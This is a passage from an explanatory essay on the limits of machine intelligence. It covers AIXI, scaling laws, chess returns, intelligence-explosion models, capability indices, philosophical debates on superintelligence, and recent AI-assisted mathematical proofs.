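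Suppose AIXI has observed 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The program "repeat 01" and the program "print 010101, then only zeros" both fit, but the first is shorter, so AIXI predicts a 0 and then a 1.

No agent can beat AIXI on this score, so the scale has a maximum. That maximum is far above any practical system, because AIXI weighs infinitely many explanations of what it observes and a real machine can weigh only a few. This also makes AIXI impossible to build. Its explanations are programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce its next output or run forever, so the weighing would never finish.

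Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, so the computation per action grows in proportion to t × 2^l. There are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a computer ten times as powerful could search programs only about three bits longer. With this brute-force search, intelligence would grow roughly with the logarithm of computing power.

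The theory does not show where people are on the scale, because the score depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitably unusual language can put almost any computable agent near the top. Genewein and colleagues call the endpoint of machine intelligence theoretically well understood, but experiments are needed to find out how much a real system gains from more computing power.

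### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

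In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing, more data and larger models. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. The usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used in training, and A is a constant. E now stands for the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error, and α determines how quickly it falls as C grows.

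Kaplan's team found an exponent α of about 0.05. Using ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%.

| Computing | Reducible error left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 million | 50% |

Kaplan's original formula did not include a minimum error that more computing can't remove. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated one, and its results imply an exponent of about 0.15, which means that ten times the computing removes about 30% of the error above that minimum. Returns diminish under both estimates, because each tenfold increase in computing removes less error than the last.

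### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long, and ten of those tokens decide whether it works. If a model's chance of getting each of the ten right rises from 50% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.006. But its chance of getting all ten right rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3.

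Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that they have not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Over this range, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

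The lowest possible loss on this test, its floor, is also unknown. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in ability. Because the floor is uncertain, it is hard to tell from past results how much additional computing power reduces the loss. With an α of 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the computing power if the floor were zero, and over 500,000 times if it were 0.6.

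Loss may also be less closely tied to ability than the milestones suggest. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that models with lower loss were better at mathematics, but asks how much of this was because everything about the models was improving at the same time.

### Chess as a test of returns

Chess has decades of data on what computing power buys. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

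1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

In hobbyists' tests from the 2010s, doubling a chess program's time per move raised its rating by more than 100 points in very fast games but only about 50 in slow ones. The gain shrinks partly because strong programs have few mistakes left to correct. Perfect play from the normal starting position almost certainly leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. Suppose a program draws nine out of ten games against a perfect opponent and loses the tenth. The perfect player scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 rating points, and no amount of computing could increase that lead.

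In chess, more computing power brings diminishing returns, but the ceiling is far above the best people. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest any person has reached, while the best programs are rated about 3600 on computer rating lists. The two scales match only roughly, but with a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would be expected to score one or two points in a hundred games.

Better methods account for much of the gap in strength between older and newer chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Stockfish, a leading free program, examines far fewer on a laptop but plays hundreds of rating points better because it evaluates positions more accurately and spends less time on bad moves.

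### Felten's argument against an intelligence explosion

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to challenge I. J. Good's claim that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

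Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. A machine's performance as a designer would depend on the logarithm of its intelligence, and intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to that performance:

dI/dt = k × log I

Under this equation, intelligence grows roughly as T log T, where T is the time elapsed. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would improve itself only four times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but says nobody can know for sure.

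The argument depends on the choice of scale, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. The Elo rating is itself a logarithm. Each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in odds. If a doubling of computing is worth 70 points, the odds grow as computing to the power 0.58. Putting that into Felten's equation in place of the logarithm gives

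dI/dt = k × I^0.58

and intelligence then grows roughly as T^2.4. That is much faster than a straight line but still slower than an exponential, so Felten's doubt about an explosion survives, though his near-linear forecast does not. Chess cannot show which equation describes AI research, because neither Elo points nor odds measure how useful a designer is.

Felten's model also leaves out numbers. Once an AI can do research as well as a person, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord sets out a standard economic model of this case, in which efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^r and

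r = 1 + λ − β

The number λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they get in each other's way. The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2, and growth is faster than exponential. With the same λ and a β of 0.9, r is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential.

Even when r is above 1, Ord thinks unlimited growth is unlikely, because each round of improvement takes time. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round takes some minimum time, such as the time needed to train a model, only a finite number can fit. Ord suggests that progress may accelerate until it reaches this minimum, continue exponentially for a while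 and then level off.

Felten's argument is about the speed of self-improvement, and it does not imply that AI will stay near the human level. Chess programs passed the best human players without an intelligence explosion, and they kept improving because people kept supplying exponentially more computing power and better methods. Even with logarithmic returns, AI in general could also pass the human level and keep improving as long as its inputs keep growing.

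### Many copies at ordinary speed

Cannell raises a different objection, arguing that because of memory limits, extra chips add copies of a mind rather than speed. In 2022 a graphics chip could do roughly as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but had about a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth. A brain-sized network would therefore have to be spread over about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies at once because the copies share each parameter fetched from memory. A million chips would run about a million copies, but no faster.

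The calculation gives a similar result with 2026 hardware. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes at one byte each. A high-end AI chip holds about 300 gigabytes, so about 350 chips could store a network of that size. If engineers divide every layer among all the chips, each chip can read its share in about 30 milliseconds, which allows 33 passes through the network per second. One pass takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, together they could do the arithmetic for about 500 copies at that speed.

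Whether 33 passes a second is fast depends on what each pass does. A detailed model of the brain might have to update every synapse 100 times a second, in which case it would run at a third of normal speed. A language model of the same size would write about 25 words a second, nine times as fast as a lecturer speaks.

Developers can also make a single copy faster. Spreading the network over 3,500 chips gives each chip a tenth as much to read, which increases speed until delays between chips become the bottleneck. Developers can also use a network that runs only some of its parameters at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate with very fast memory, reported about 3,000 tokens a second in 2025 for a model with 120 billion parameters,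 many times the usual speed of commercial models.

Cannell was therefore right that adding chips mostly allows more copies of a model to run. But "ordinary speed" is too pessimistic for models of current sizes. The objection is strongest if human-level intelligence requires as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Kimi K2 has a hundredth of that number of parameters, and nobody has shown how many are necessary.

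### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual AI tests soon become too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, assuming that a model's chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

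The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better methods as extra hardware, has grown about tenfold a year. Together these figures suggest that the score rises roughly 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. As with Elo, this doesn't show whether returns diminish, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by a constant factor.

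Progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth on three of four measures, including the index, from about the time reasoning models appeared. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

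Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's later investigation of Anthropic, which reported another acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. It saw no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

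*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, both companies got the same one-time boost, and the second doubling is not evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

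Index scores may also exaggerate how useful the models have become, because real work is messier than test questions that a computer can mark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts extrapolated from test scores with data from inside OpenAI on the length of real tasks that AI completes. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than forecast.

### OpenAI's loss record

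*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady exponential growth in computing power would instead make loss fall more slowly each year, because each tenfold increase removes a fixed share of a shrinking reducible error.

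OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. It gives automation a smaller part, but reports that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, applying two years of research with far more hardware. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

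Earlier reporting supports the first half of that account. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less computing for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP and used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Ord has suggested that the sharp bend might come from how OpenAI measured loss, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. If OpenAI was catching up, loss should soon fall more slowly again, so the slope since February is a poor guide to how much additional computing lowers loss in the long run.

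Loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

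| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also need computing power, so the comparison shows that how much computing power improves a model depends heavily on where developers use it.

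### Gains from computing and gains from better methods

Genewein and colleagues attribute the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute to three sources. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and hardware for 17%.

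*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how much algorithms contribute each year, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold. These estimates usually include gains from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the two by training small models with every combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates. However, their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some methods may help more at larger scales.

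Anthropic's recent models suggest that better methods can achieve a lot with less computing power. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is under a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 in 2025. The effects of better methods and more computing power are still hard to separate, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which also use computing power. A company with ten times the hardware can test more ideas, even if it never trains a model ten times as large.

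### Where the gains might stop

No curve of this kind rises forever. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that AI might reach:

- Limits of intelligence itself apply even to an ideal reasoner, which would still need experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a game from a bad enough position.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resources apply even with the best possible hardware and algorithms. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
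- Limits of the hardware paradigm arise because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm arise because the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing than some other kind of program.
- Limits of training data arise because much knowledge is missing from the available data, especially skills that people can't put into words.
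- Earlier limits may come from flaws in the AI that starts the process, so that improvement stalls before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

AIXI is the first of these ceilings, and AI developers are nowhere near it. The limits of a hardware or algorithmic paradigm last only until someone finds a better one, as programmers did several times in chess. Training data could hold AI back much sooner. Ord notes that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on other tasks. If so, even unlimited computing power might leave an AI built with present methods below human level in some fields, though far above it in mathematics and programming.

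## Whether human thinking already reaches everything that can be understood

Rising test scores show that machines are improving, but not whether they could understand things that people cannot. Bostrom called this ability quality superintelligence, and Legg's comparison of hardware is not direct evidence that it is possible. Some thinkers argue that it cannot exist, either because people can already understand everything that has an explanation or because intelligence is not something a machine could have more of.

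### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out every step such a computer takes. With enough time and paper, a person can therefore run any program.
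3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this method works for any subject.
4. A mind that understood more than people would have to run programs that people can't run, or have more speed and memory. Step 2 rules out the programs.
5. Machines can therefore add only speed and memory, which people can also get by using computers.

Deutsch compares the view that some of nature is beyond human understanding to belief in the supernatural. He argues that if part of nature had no explanation that people could grasp, any story about it would be as good as any other, including the story that Zeus rules there.

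The step about running programs is well founded, since Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person working with pencil and paper. But running a program doesn't require understanding it. A clerk who did a chess program's arithmetic by hand would produce excellent moves without seeing why they were good. So Deutsch also needs to claim that guessing and criticism work for every subject, and the support for that is historical. People have explained starlight and heredity, which their ancestors had no need to understand. This record is impressive, but it includes only the problems people have solved.

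### What speed and memory decide

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, speed and memory can limit what anyone understands in practice. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. A person doing these by hand, at one operation every ten seconds, would need about 63,000 years to produce one token.

The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more realistic example. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would finish in 16 years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines within five days.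 Reading that version at the same pace would take 26 days.

The shorter version supports Deutsch, since the proof had been beyond a human reader mainly because of its length. But not every proof can be shortened this much. No computable formula can take the length of a theorem and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. Some short theorems therefore have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. Some proofs are also too long for machines to check, though machines can handle longer ones than people can.

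Even if a machine can surpass people only in speed and memory, it could work out in a year what people could work out in principle but would not in a thousand years.

### Truths that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn took nearly the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, could not grasp the idea of an electron even with extra time. Since evolution also produced the human brain, McGinn expects people to be closed to some truths too.

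McGinn's main candidate for something humans cannot understand is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection and neurons by observation, and neither method reveals both. McGinn argues that no concept people can form from either source will connect experiences to neurons.

A defender of Deutsch can reply that the monkey is a poor comparison because monkeys do not create explanations at all. People would then differ from monkeys in more than how much they can understand, and there may be no further level above explaining. The dispute is then about whether the human ability to form concepts is fully general, and neither philosopher has a proof.

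If McGinn is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might understand things that no person could learn. Deutsch's view implies that people could follow anything a machine discovered, given enough time and a good teacher. Neither view gives a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

AI also offers a way to look for closed truths. One sign of such a truth would be a theory that a machine uses to make reliable predictions but that no expert can learn, even after years of teaching. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, ran a small experiment with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal activity that did not seem to appear in human games, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four did better on test positions afterward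 than before. The study had no control group, but it suggests that people can learn at least some of the new concepts a machine forms.

### Whether superintelligence is a single thing

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a general intelligence that engineers could scale up. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and expects AI to bring better gadgets rather than a superintelligence.

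Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever described an ideal general intelligence. AIXI is such a description, and the Legg–Hutter score is based on much the same definition of intelligence as Pinker's. The variety of goals and environments does not stop one agent from doing well in most of them.

Aaronson illustrated superintelligence with an example instead of defining it. He imagined an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity some days later. In a year, it would do as much thinking as Einstein at his peak could have done in a thousand years. Aaronson thinks that if similar copies of John von Neumann and other great thinkers were added, almost anyone would call the result superintelligent.

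Pinker replied that a faster Einstein would also give bad advice faster, since Einstein was wrong about much of quantum physics and proposed a world government as the remedy for the threat of war. He added that a constant gain in speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, the same difficulty that a brute-force version of AIXI faces. He argued that the quality of the search is what matters.

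This reply applies to a machine that tries theories blindly, which Einstein did not do. Aaronson pointed out that the imagined AI starts with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and is then sped up. Pinker's stronger argument is that new theories also need experiments, which a faster thinker still has to wait for.

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answered an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, so statisticians can summarise their scores in one number, called g. Constantin asked why g could not keep rising past the highest human score. Pinker replied that g is like an athlete's overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers also tend to be good fencers, but he argued that the overall score does not explain how bodies work and that extrapolating it does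 not produce a superathlete. He compared superintelligence with Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no known mechanism could provide.

Aaronson replied that if people would recognise superintelligence when they saw it, the remaining question is whether physics allows it. He saw no reason to think the brain was anywhere near the physical limit on intelligence, because the birth canal and the food supply limited its size and evolution never shaped it for subjects such as algebraic number theory.

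Events since 2022 support Aaronson on the main point. Pinker thought AI's successes came from engineering aimed at one problem at a time, and noted that nobody used GPT-3 to write legal briefs or answer email. By 2026, companies were selling models that could each write software, answer email and prove theorems. But Pinker was right that skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. The same models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

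### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem in support. David Wolpert and William Macready proved its best-known version in 1997.

The theorem is about searching a finite set of candidates, X. A function f gives each candidate a score from a finite set, Y. A search method looks at one candidate after another, never the same one twice, and may use all the scores it has seen to choose the next. For any two methods a and b, any number of steps m and any sequence of scores d,

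Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f from X to Y. Averaged over all functions with equal weight, every search method therefore performs equally well.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens box A and finds a prize, which leaves four arrangements. Box B contains a prize in two of them, and so does box C, so finding the prize in A doesn't help the searcher decide which to open next.

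The theorem's conclusion depends on giving every arrangement equal weight, which describes a world of pure noise, whereas real data are full of regularities. A page of 2,000 random letters and spaces contains about 9,500 bits, but English carries only about 1 bit per character, so a page of English contains about 2,000 bits. Only about one in 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ random pages would look like English. A model that has learned English does badly on many of the others, and in the theorem's average this cancels its success, even though nobody needs the model to read those pages.

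The theorem applies to people too. If it ruled out superhuman intelligence, it would also rule out a scientist doing better than someone who guesses at random. Every learner still needs assumptions that suit its world. The Legg–Hutter score includes such an assumption by giving simpler environments more weight. People and machines share the same world, and people's assumptions evolved for finding food and living in groups. An AI might do better in quantum physics with assumptions suited to that field.

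Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related objection in the magazine's 2017 article *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly is right that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, but the comparison is still clear when one system is better than another on nearly every dimension. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence uses this kind of comparison, since it requires better performance on virtually all tasks.

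Kelly also asked what evidence there is that people are not already at or near the maximum of intelligence. In 2017 the best evidence came from games such as chess, where programs were far better than every human player, but only in a narrow domain with fixed rules. Mathematics has since provided better evidence.

### Whether tools count as human ability

Chollet's more lasting point is that a brain achieves little alone. A person with a modern brain who grew up outside any society would not become a scientist, because most human ability comes from language, books and tools. This is a good reason to doubt that a better processor alone would be enough, but it is a weaker argument against present AI systems, which learn from much of what civilisation has written and can use many of its tools.

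Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among people's tools, whereas Genewein and colleagues allow humans only the technology of 2010. If a mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Narayanan and Kapoor would count the proof as a gain in human ability. Genewein and colleagues would count only what mathematicians could do with technology up to 2010, and mathematicians had by then tried to prove the hypothesis for about 150 years without success. Both descriptions would be true, but the first does not show whether the mathematician or the AI did the thinking.

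Alpöge partly answers this in the note announcing the proof. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler setting that he understood, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He warns that his summary of the parts in which Claude was the expert might make no sense. Astronomers may not know how every part of a telescope works, but they know why a sharper image helps them. Claude, by contrast, supplied mathematical ideas that Alpöge had not yet mastered.

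### The abstraction barrier

A system trained on human text learns human concepts and may be unable to form any others. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possible obstacle, the abstraction barrier. In a thought experiment, they ask whether a language model trained only on texts from before Isaac Newton could arrive at his physics, or would only become better at reproducing earlier writers' ideas.

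Training a model to predict text does little to push it beyond what the writers of that text understood. The model is rewarded for guessing what a writer in 1650 would put next, and knowing the law of gravity would hardly help with that. More computing power might just make it a better imitator.

But Newton also learned from pre-Newtonian texts. He had Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies, and he could check a guess against measurements. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker at the Moon. A falling apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration calculated from its orbit. Reinforcement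 learning can reward a system for matching measurements, and so for finding the law, whatever its training texts contained. However, this helps only if the system sometimes makes a good guess.

Researchers have begun to build models that could test this. In December 2025, a team from the universities of Zurich and Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The team built them to study how people in the past thought, not to make discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

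In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on English texts published before 1931. Those texts contained no computer programs, but Talkie could write very simple ones when given a few examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real but small step beyond its training texts, and the examples had already shown it what a program looks like.

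If one of these models failed to discover relativity, that would not prove much, because it may have had too little training text. Llama 3 trained on almost 200 times as much text as Ranke-4B, and far less writing survives from before 1913 than from today. A success could also be misleading, because a single old book with a modern introduction can leak later knowledge into the training data. Testing models on unsolved problems in mathematics avoids this leak, since no text contains the answers.

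### Old and new ideas in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½. The function's zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

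The proof clearly builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. He used it to give an elementary proof of a similar hypothesis about the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. The method is to construct a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. For example, x³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity 20 at every solution, there can be at most 50 solutions.

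Mathematicians could not apply this method directly to the primes, because finding multiplicity involves differentiation and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a simplified setting that combined two ideas, one of which he calls "new and shocking". In the full problem, he and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed chaining together about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

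The Czech news report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, from Root.cz, summarises one central idea from Rubinstein's explanation. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very high powers but cannot be large. This is useful because the two properties together can force an object to be zero. For example, a whole number between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) must be zero.

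Most of the proof's other ingredients were already known. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds of a kind that comes from Iwasawa theory, all standard tools of modern number theory. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought, after a very early look, that the proof used the full power of recent work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory with the study of symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

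Mathematicians have not agreed on how much of the proof is new. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that it was too early to tell whether the proof was a deep conceptual advance or a skilful use of existing techniques. So far, the proof seems to make a new connection, the second of Tao's two possibilities, and to contain at least one new idea, but no commentator has identified a whole new theory in it. It is also hard to divide credit for the new idea between Alpöge and Claude, because they had worked together for months.

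People are quickly coming to understand the proof. By 22 November, two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduced the central inequality to 13 statements that still had no proof in ordinary mathematical language. So far nothing suggests that the argument is closed to human minds in McGinn's sense.

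### The invariant subspace problem and other results

The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is easier to trace. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat space, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points stay inside it when the operator moves them. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator has one. Hilbert space, which physicists use in quantum mechanics, has infinitely many dimensions. The problem was whether every operator on Hilbert space that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor also has an invariant subspace.

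*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the history of the question of whether every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces, but in the broader class of Banach spaces. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof that every operator on Hilbert space has one, but withdrew it when a gap came to light. An internal Claude model found a counterexample on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic published it on 2 December in a five-page paper with a Lean proof. An audit by Go Check Yourself (2026) confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, and three independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

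Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence based on nilpotent operators, which give zero when applied enough times. For example, the rule that turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b) gives (0, 0, 0) when applied three times. Each of these operators acts on finitely many dimensions, and the number of dimensions grows along the sequence.

The main idea of Claude's proof came partly from another AI result. On 5 November Claude read a construction from an OpenAI proof about hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay in place under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator without hyperinvariant subspaces may still have invariant ones, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude joined copies of the same block with small disturbances. Claude's proof is a clever change to a known method. It is short enough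 for specialists to read in full, so for decades the obstacle had been finding the proof rather than understanding it.

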